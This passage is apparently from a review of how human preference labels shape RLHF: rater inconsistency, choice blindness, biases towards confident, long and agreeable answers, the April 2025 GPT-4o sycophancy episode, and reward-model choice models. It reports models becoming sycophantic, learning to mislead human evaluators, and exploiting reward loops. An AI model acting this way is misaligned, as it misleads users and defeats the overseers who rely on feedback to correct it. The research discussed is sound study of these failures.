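Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency changes which requests are judged harmful. PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so they grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from grouping that person's scores at random. They counted a ratio well below 1 as consistent.

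The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent raters are more permissive, and that counting everyone's votes equally therefore makes harmful requests look safer.

The ratio doesn't separate unstable raters from discerning ones, though. Suppose one person scores five requests about self-harm 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100, and another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variances are 26 and 800. If random groups of either person's scores have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.03 and 0.8. The second person looks far less consistent, but may have noticed that some requests were milder. Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests across the whole range of harm, so a careful rater should give varied scores. The first person's scores are bunched near 100, which makes their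 average higher (92 against 60) as well as their variance lower. This may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

The paper claims that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. To get this result, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and recorded whether most of them scored a request above 50. They compared draws from all the raters with draws from the more consistent half.

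The detailed results don't clearly match the claimed 18.6 per cent. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half voted, which is 11.3 per cent of the 150 requests in PluriHarms. The higher figure would fit if only about 91 requests were analysed, or if the researchers added the 11 verdicts that changed when only the *inconsistent* half voted, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 per cent. Some verdicts are likely to change whichever raters are removed, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline requests, on which a few votes can decide the majority. It would be fairer to compare the result with the number of verdicts that change when researchers remove half the raters at random.

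Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is unknown whether filtering would improve a model. They also found that age, politics, education and personality hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people. Inconsistency varied more between themes than between people.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

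In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people which of two faces they preferred, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many confidently gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with 50 people, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from the dataset Anthropic released with its 2022 project. After four of these choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the person's choice and asked them to justify it. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet,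 the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

The justifications suggest that participants were less blind than the 9 per cent implies.

| What the person wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that matched the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that matched the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

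About a third of the time, then, people still seemed to remember what they had liked about their original choice. They clearly adopted the wrong answer in about a fifth of cases. (AI models did the first sorting of the justifications, followed by a manual check.)

Ordinary labelling software also records the original click and doesn't swap it afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that 91 per cent of labels are wrong. It doesn't show that people would choose differently a second time either, which Wu leaves for future research. Wu's more direct evidence about the labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing ones only 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

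Wu also tested 15 AI models as judges. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. Some of the models that rarely accepted the claim seem to have relied on their written reasons to reject it. When Wu had models initially give only the letter of their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, and three other models accepted the claim significantly more often. Six still rejected it almost every time.

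Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91 per cent of the time. The models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, and newer judges may behave differently. Developers who use AI feedback also don't normally challenge a judge's choice.

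### How much damage do unstable labels do?

Wu's last experiment tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu randomly reversed between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained two small reward models on the results. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at about 16 per cent wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33 per cent for the larger. Accuracy hardly changed. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points.

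Like random clicks, a modest share of random reversals shrinks a majority without overturning it, and accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. If a fraction p of raters prefer answer A, and someone reverses a share s of the labels at random, A's new share is

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

which can also be written

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

Reversing a quarter of the labels reduces a 70 per cent majority to 60 per cent, halfway to an even split. The score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. With enough votes on each pair, the order would not change until half of all labels were reversed.

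A smaller gap is not necessarily harmful. Training depends on the reward divided by β, the strength of the penalty for changing the model, so if all the rewards halve, a developer can halve β and get the same model. Changes in the order of answers are more serious. With 30 per cent of labels reversed, the smaller reward model ranked about 20 per cent of test pairs the opposite way from one trained on the original labels.

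Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. When half the labels had been reversed, they contained no information, and the picks were no better than random. But the corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the picks were improving.

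The damage was much worse when Wu reversed the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps. People are probably least certain about these pairs, so mistakes may well be concentrated there. But a rater with no opinion who clicks at random would get only about half of them "wrong", whereas Wu reversed them all. The result is therefore better evidence of the harm a shared bias on close pairs could do than of the effect of non-attitudes.

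### Better noise models, clearer cases and carelessness

Developers could reply that they already have statistical tools for unreliable raters. One option is to add a reliability score kᵢ for each rater i to the choice model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kᵢ(r(A) − r(B))))

If a rater's k is zero, the formula treats each of their votes as a coin toss and the reward model learns nothing from them, which is the right way to handle a non-attitude. But since inconsistency depends more on the topic than on the person, each rater might need a different k for each topic. Without repeated questions, developers would also have to estimate k from how often a rater disagrees with others, so someone with unusual but settled views would seem to be answering at random. k also wouldn't correct for a change of wording that shifts most people's answers in the same direction, as may have happened with the reactor.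 Ghafouri and colleagues are right that a single noise setting cannot handle all these cases, although more elaborate models could handle some of them.

A second reply is that preferences are stable when one answer is clearly better, which Ghafouri and colleagues themselves think likely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some evidence for this. Participants who first called an answer "much better" preferred it again 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for "slightly better". These percentages are consistent with 34 out of 46 comparisons and 17 out of 29, and with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. Even the "much better" preferences changed about a quarter of the time, though the questions were about personal taste.

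People's ratings can be more consistent when the question is more concrete. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how alike two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same pairs in reversed order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Similarity is easier to judge than helpfulness, so preferences may be less stable than this, but the result suggests that the instability comes partly from the question.

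Carelessness is harder to rule out. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. But an attentive person can become careless later in a long task, and PRISM took 70 minutes on average. When someone scores the same greeting 10 and then 100, a slip of the slider seems at least as likely as the lack of an opinion. Another person scored the milder cat story 100 and the more graphic one 6, and the researchers admit that they can't rule out confusion about the scale.

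Developers could help to separate these explanations by including some easy pairs among the questions they repeat. A careless rater should contradict themselves on easy and difficult pairs alike, while a rater who merely lacks an opinion should do so mainly when the answers are similarly good. Developers could also offer a "no preference" button and see whether raters contradict themselves less often. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a labelling job of 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

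## Which biases do raters pass on when the criterion is vague?

Random ratings mostly cancel out, but raters who all take the same shortcut bias the reward model in one direction. Raters can see at a glance which of two answers is longer, friendlier or sounds more confident, but checking whether the answers are accurate can take a long time. If the instructions ask only for the "better" answer, a rater can reasonably decide that any of these features makes an answer better. Researchers have mostly studied biases towards confidence, length, familiar wording and agreement with the user.

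Raters can favour features such as warmth or confidence because their instructions are unclear or because they lack relevant knowledge, and the remedies differ. One rater knows that ibuprofen is risky with some blood-pressure tablets but picks answer A, the less safe one, because it is warmer and nobody has explained that safety comes first. A clearer instruction could change that choice. Another rater has been told to pick the safer answer but has never heard of the risk, and picks A because it sounds sure. Clearer wording probably wouldn't prevent that mistake, because the rater needs medical knowledge or time to look things up.

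### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimates how much different kinds of error lower raters' scores when raters use whatever criteria they think important. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5. The texts, mostly written by four language models, summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. Another group checked them for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Refusals lowered the scores most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request had much less effect.

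We can't tell from the scores alone whether the first group noticed the factual errors and forgave them, or missed them. A second experiment, with 1,500 texts, helps to answer this. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowdworkers to look for errors in the answers. They also checked about 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

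| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Workers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. Cautious answers contained the fewest factual errors, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, but the workers reported the most errors in them.

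Vague instructions can't explain this, because the workers were asked a specific question ("Is the response factually incorrect?") and were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A likelier cause is the time checking takes. They earned 60p for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and the median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. The exact gaps are uncertain, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and accept that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased.

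Spelling out the criteria made some difference to the scores. In the first experiment, the workers who looked for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the other group's scores did. Some of this may be a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every specific judgement. When the researchers showed an answer under the wrong request, workers rightly marked it as irrelevant but also found more factual errors in it, although its facts hadn't changed.

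More assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may strike people as more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than other models whose answers scored equally well. The models differed in other ways too, so Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than it improves quality.

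Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators but not better at the task. This is more worrying than a preference for a confident tone, because training made the wrong answers harder to catch. Clear instructions offer little protection when evaluators are already looking for the correct answer and still approve a wrong one.

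### Longer answers and familiar ones

Raters can easily mistake length for thoroughness. The crowdworkers in Hosking's study scored longer answers higher until the answers became repetitive. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study's researchers attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

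A clearer instruction could plausibly reduce this bias, because raters can see how long an answer is and can mark down padding if asked. The developers would first have to decide how much detail they want. Of the two ibuprofen answers, B is longer and safer, so an instruction to prefer short answers would lead raters to choose the wrong one.

Raters have trouble noticing when they favor text because its wording is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have a *typicality bias*, a preference for conventional text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read. The paper links this preference to mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers. Its example is a model that answers every request for a coffee joke with the one about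 the coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged.

Typicality can be measured by the probability p₀(y) that a model gives to an answer y before any preference training. If raters value an answer's quality plus α times the logarithm of this probability, the learned reward is

r(y) = quality(y) + α ln p₀(y)

Putting this into the formula for RLHF's exact solution gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

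The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so training raises each answer's starting probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has three equally funny jokes, which it tells 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2 and the percentages become 78, 20 and 2. If α is 0.4 and β is still 0.1, the model tells the first joke 97 per cent of the time.

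*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It uses 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two models supplies the probabilities. Both estimates are clearly above zero. However, typical answers may also be clearer or more complete, and matching the pairs on correctness doesn't remove those advantages. The estimates also use the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula.

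Developers who want variety could ask raters to reward originality. But a rater who has to choose between two equally good jokes may still pick the more familiar one. Training on such choices doesn't remove all of the model's variety. Asking a model for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

Not every kind of training narrows a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on sample answers can leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. It also notes that preference training has reduced diversity in earlier studies.

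### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether raters encourage it. They used 23 features to describe pairs of answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data, then used a statistical model to estimate how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, all else being equal.

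This finding became the standard explanation for sycophancy, but agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore examined whether the user's claim was valid as well as whether the answer supported it. They used an AI grader on samples from Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena (which collects votes from members of the public who compare chatbots) and Community Alignment (which has annotators in five countries). The grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92 per cent of the time.

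The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

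In Anthropic's data, raters favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement more when the moral claim was invalid, so a model trained on their choices could learn to endorse bad behaviour. The two answers were equally agreeable in 40 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset. In the remaining pairs, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

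Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three projects led people to judge in different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter may choose a personal favourite, while an annotator in a project about diverse values may think harder about whether agreement is right. If so, a clearer criterion might reduce sycophancy in the data. But the datasets also differ in users, topics and models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the question.

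Raters may also judge differently when the request is their own. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that a rater might favour agreement out of kindness to the user or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Raters who write their own requests always share the user's beliefs, so the researchers conjecture, but have not tested, that these raters' choices will produce more sycophantic models. If they are right, Anthropic's decision in 2022 to have workers judge their own conversations had a drawback, because workers who knew what they wanted were still badly placed to notice when they were wrong.

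### How training enlarges a small preference

A slight bias among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Consider two answers that are equally good and differ only in tone, one confident and one cautious. The starting model gives each of them half the time, and 55 per cent of raters prefer the confident one. The score gap is

r(confident) − r(cautious) = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

If β, the strength of the penalty for changing the model, is 0.1, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the confident answer by exp(0.20/0.1) ≈ 7.4. The trained model then gives it 88 per cent of the time.

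This calculation assumes that the model can give only these two answers, that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly, that nothing else affects the reward, and that training reaches the exact solution. Real training may stop earlier. With β = 1, the model would only match the raters' 55 per cent.

Length has more room to increase than tone does. If raters prefer the longer answer by 55 to 45 for every extra 50 words, each extra 50 words adds about 0.20 to an answer's score under the Bradley–Terry formula. An answer with 200 extra words would therefore score 0.80 higher and should win 69 per cent of the time. In practice, the preference would fade once the answer became repetitive.

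The bias in this example is more serious if the confident answer is wrong and the cautious one is right. Suppose a share n of raters notice the error and always choose the cautious answer, while the rest still split 55 to 45 in favour of the confident one. The confident answer then receives 0.55 × (1 − n) of the votes.

| Raters who notice the error | Votes for the wrong answer | Wrong answers after training, β = 0.1 |
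|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 88% |
| 5% | 52% | 71% |
| 10% | 49.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 44% | 8% |

The wrong answer loses its majority only if more than one rater in 11 notices the error. In Hosking's experiment, crowdworkers reported errors in authoritative answers about 9 per cent as often as the researchers did. That is close to the threshold, although it isn't the same as one worker's chance of spotting one error. The table also shows that training enlarges majorities in favour of the truth, so a moderate improvement in checking can make a large difference to the model.

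Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Training makes agreement with a false belief more common if exp(r/β) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for corrections. The exponential gives very high scores extra weight. For example, suppose corrections all score 0.2, while nine agreeing answers in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 1. Corrections have the higher average score (0.2 against 0.1), and with β = 1 training makes them more common. With β = 0.1, the rare agreeing answer with a score of 1 outweighs everything else, and agreement becomes more common instead. (The paper defines β the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation.)

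Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They added false beliefs to factual questions, with phrases such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", then generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question and scored them with the models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

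These reward models mostly scored the correction higher, but exceptions were common. The scores are only indirect evidence about raters, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer may score agreement higher even if the people who trained it didn't prefer agreement.

The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If the two answers in the first example differed in agreement instead of confidence, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the raters' preference and leave the model equally likely to give either answer. The researchers prove that the smallest sufficient penalty keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement with it, and the researchers did not test the penalty in training.

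### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved ratings from users, who had no written criterion. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

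OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

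Some invented numbers show how a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.8 lower on users' clicks. If the main reward has 70 per cent of the weight and clicks have 30, the honest answer still leads by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.11. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.15.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The automatic tests looked good, and most users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

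The trial couldn't have settled the matter, because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users click thumbs-up when a model flatters them, a more flattering model will score well both in training and in a test that counts those clicks.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It had also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback.

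OpenAI's written objective was clear, since its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. But users who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down were judging something else, perhaps only whether they had enjoyed the reply. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings while keeping the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much those ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy.

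### How much sycophancy comes from raters?

Models may already be sycophantic before anyone compares their answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of their training. Three benchmarks measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

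After training on sample answers but before preference training, the models were on average as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest of these rises was in how often Tülu 3 echoed users' opinions, which went from 84.8 to 92 per cent. OLMo 3's score on the same benchmark rose even more, by 11.7 points, in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

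These results count against the idea that preference training creates most sycophancy, at least in models of this size. Human raters could still have contributed indirectly, because other models wrote much of the sample data, and those models had probably gone through preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this influence. They also found that preferred answers were more sycophantic on average than rejected ones in all three sets of preference data, as measured by the models' internal activity.

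Explicit criteria can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge. The judge's written criteria emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness or social harmony in some versions and played them down in others. Emphasising these values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random shifted the rate in both directions. Still, a developer who replaces "better" with "more supportive" may make the criterion clearer but the model more sycophantic.

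Some sycophancy also arises after training. When the same researchers put a profile of the user before the question, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Passing a bias back to people

Raters also learn from the AI systems they teach. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

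The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements. On new groups of faces, it chose "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. They suspected that it was relying on the bias to compensate for noisy labels, since people had been right only 63 per cent of the time. To check, they trained it on other labels with the same 3-point bias.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Classifier's "more sad" answers |
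|---|---|---|
| Correct, except for a 3-point bias | 97% | 53% |
| People's judgements | 63% | 65% |
| Random, with a 3-point bias | 50% | 100% |

When labels are random, the pictures contain no clue to them, so a classifier does best by always giving the more common answer, "more sad", which matches 53 per cent of the labels. If it gave that answer only 53 per cent of the time, it would match about 50 per cent (0.53² + 0.47²). A reward model can instead record the 53 to 47 split as a small difference in score, but reinforcement learning can then widen the split. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 and two answers that start out equally common, the split becomes 77 to 23.

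In the last stage, new participants judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's verdict and could change their answer. They did so in about a third of the cases where its verdict differed from theirs. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" also rose, from 49.9 per cent before they saw any verdicts to an average of 56.3 per cent during the sessions with the classifier, reaching 61.4 per cent in the final block. By then they were more biased than the people whose judgements had trained the classifier.

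Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the classifier. Participants who learned from the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, not significantly more than the first group, and people who then saw these participants' answers did not become more biased. Bias also grew less when participants saw the classifier's answers but thought a person had given them.

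Similarly, raters who spend their days reading confident, agreeable text from chatbots may come to expect good answers to sound like that. However, raters usually see a model's answers without the model's ranking of them, and helpfulness has no correct value comparable to the average expression of 12 faces. The experiment also didn't test whether a second classifier, trained on the participants' more biased judgements, would be more biased than the first.

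## What goes wrong when the algorithm misreads the question the rater answered?

Raters can judge carefully and still teach an AI model the wrong thing if the training algorithm treats their choices as answers to a different question. The algorithm's choice model contains its assumption about which question they answered. The Bradley–Terry model by itself doesn't specify what a score measures. When raters compare longer stretches of behaviour, such as a robot's movements or a whole conversation, they might judge what the AI achieved in the part they saw, or how sensible its decisions were. These two criteria can lead to opposite choices.

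### Points collected and decisions made

In an example based on one in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a delivery van drives around a grid. It loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin it collects and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the run. Each coin can be collected only once. The van starts six moves from the goal, and a rater compares two clips of three moves each. In the first clip, the van drives directly away from the goal and picks up a coin on each of its last two moves. In the second, it drives towards the goal and finds no coins.

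*Partial return* is the total reward within a clip. The first clip earns −3 + 2 = −1 and the second earns −3. If raters judge by partial return, the first clip leads by 2, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will choose it 88 per cent of the time.

Many people would surely choose the second clip, because the van is now halfway to its 50 points. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose a choice model that allows for this. It uses *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best available decisions:

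regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

V is the most that the van can still earn from a given position. At the start it is 50 − 6 = 44. After the first clip the van is nine moves from the goal, so V is 41, and after the second it is three moves away, so V is 47. This gives

first clip: 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4

second clip: 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0

Less regret is better, so the second clip now leads by 4, and the formula predicts that raters will choose it 98 per cent of the time.

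When chance plays a part, the regret of a decision depends on its expected result, not its actual one. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it was a poor decision. To judge by regret, raters therefore have to be able to recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less realistic when people lack expertise, as most people comparing two answers about ibuprofen would.

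### What the learner gets wrong

Suppose the learner is given the penalty for a move and the value of the goal, and only has to estimate the value of a coin. The raters follow one of the two choice models exactly, and the learner assumes either that model or the other one.

| How raters judge | What the learner assumes | Value it infers for a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Partial return | +1 |
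| Regret | Regret | +1 |
| Regret | Partial return | −2 |
| Partial return | Regret | +4 |

In the third row, 98 per cent of raters choose the clip without coins, which implies a gap of 4 points. Both clips have three moves, so a learner that assumes partial return can attribute the gap only to the coins, and it assigns each coin a value of −2 points. If two coins lay on the shortest road to the goal, the van would drive two moves out of its way to avoid them.

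In the fourth row, 88 per cent of raters choose the clip with coins. A learner that assumes regret concludes that fetching the coins was the better decision by 2 points. The detour takes six extra moves, three out and three back, so the learner infers that the two coins are worth 8 points together. The van then collects them before going to the goal and finishes with 40 points instead of 44.

Real learners usually know less in advance and can give any value to any move. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if such a learner assumes partial return when raters judge by regret, it learns the *optimal advantage* of each move, which is the negative of the move's regret. For the van, a move towards the goal gets 0, a plain move away gets −2, and a move away that picks up a coin gets −1. None of these values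 includes the 50 points for reaching the goal.

This does little harm by itself. A van that treats these numbers as rewards still takes the shortest route, because moving towards the goal scores zero and every other move scores below zero. The numbers are easier to learn from than the real rewards, since the van finds out about each mistake immediately. Knox and colleagues offer this as a reason why training that assumes partial return tends to work well even though the assumption describes people poorly.

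The predicted choices don't determine where the zero point lies. If the learner adds 3 to the value of every move, both clips gain 9 points and every predicted choice stays the same. But a move towards the goal is now worth 3 and a plain move away is worth 1, so the van earns 4 points each time it drives one step out and back. It can repeat this forever as long as it never reaches the goal. According to Knox and colleagues, the consequences of such errors depend on how much reward the AI can collect in a loop that returns it to where it started. In their 2022 work, they had already found that learners assuming partial return performed catastrophically badly in grid tasks that end at a goal, unless the researchers added a correction.

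Comparisons that include runs which finish early can determine the constant, because a finished run gets no reward for its remaining steps. Another solution is to stop treating the numbers as rewards and have the van make the move with the highest number in each position. Adding 3 to every number doesn't change which move that is. Knox and colleagues prefer this method, which is also simpler because it skips the usual search for a plan that maximises total reward.

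### Which model fits people's choices?

To find out how people actually judge, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and taught them a larger version of the delivery game. The rewards appeared as dollars, and participants learned that the aim was to make as much money as possible. After practicing driving the van, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred crashing into a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

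Average loss measures how well each model predicted these choices, and lower is better. The losses are easier to read when converted back into probabilities.

| Choice model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well, partly because participants could answer "same" and no model can do better than chance on those answers. A second test supports regret more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that left the van better placed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

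The better fit mattered most when data were scarce. Learners that assumed regret found near-perfect routes more often than those that assumed partial return when they had between about 18 and 90 choices to learn from. With about 180 or more, both kinds always did. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of choices solely to help the learner that assumed partial return, and without it that learner's van did worse than one that moved at random.

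These participants had a far clearer objective than most chatbot raters. They knew the value of each coin and crash, and had passed a test on those values. Even so, their choices did not match the model of judgement that most algorithms assume. Explaining the objective to raters leaves open whether they should judge the results in the clip or the decisions that led to those results.

People who judge by regret also give the learner more information. Suppose the van can take a safe road worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning some prize or losing 10 points. On average, the gamble earns half a point if the prize is 11 and loses half a point if it is 9, so it is worth taking only in the first case. Raters who always choose the clip with the higher return will rank the win first, the safe road second and the loss last in both cases, so the learner can't tell whether to gamble. Raters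 who always choose the better decision will prefer both outcomes of the gamble to the safe road if the prize is 11, and the safe road to both if it is 9. More generally, Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons from raters who judge by regret, a learner can always recover rewards that lead to the right behaviour. This isn't guaranteed when raters judge by partial return.

### Changing the raters to suit the formula

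Developers could respond by adopting a better choice model or by getting raters to judge the way their current model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026) tests the second approach in the delivery game. In each experiment, all participants learned the rewards, and some then received extra help or a different question. The researchers checked whether these people's choices fitted the target choice model better than a control group's did, and whether a learner that assumed the target model found better routes.

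| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (changed / control) | Closer to the target? | Better learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the number for each clip | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Trained people to use the model | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | No, worse |
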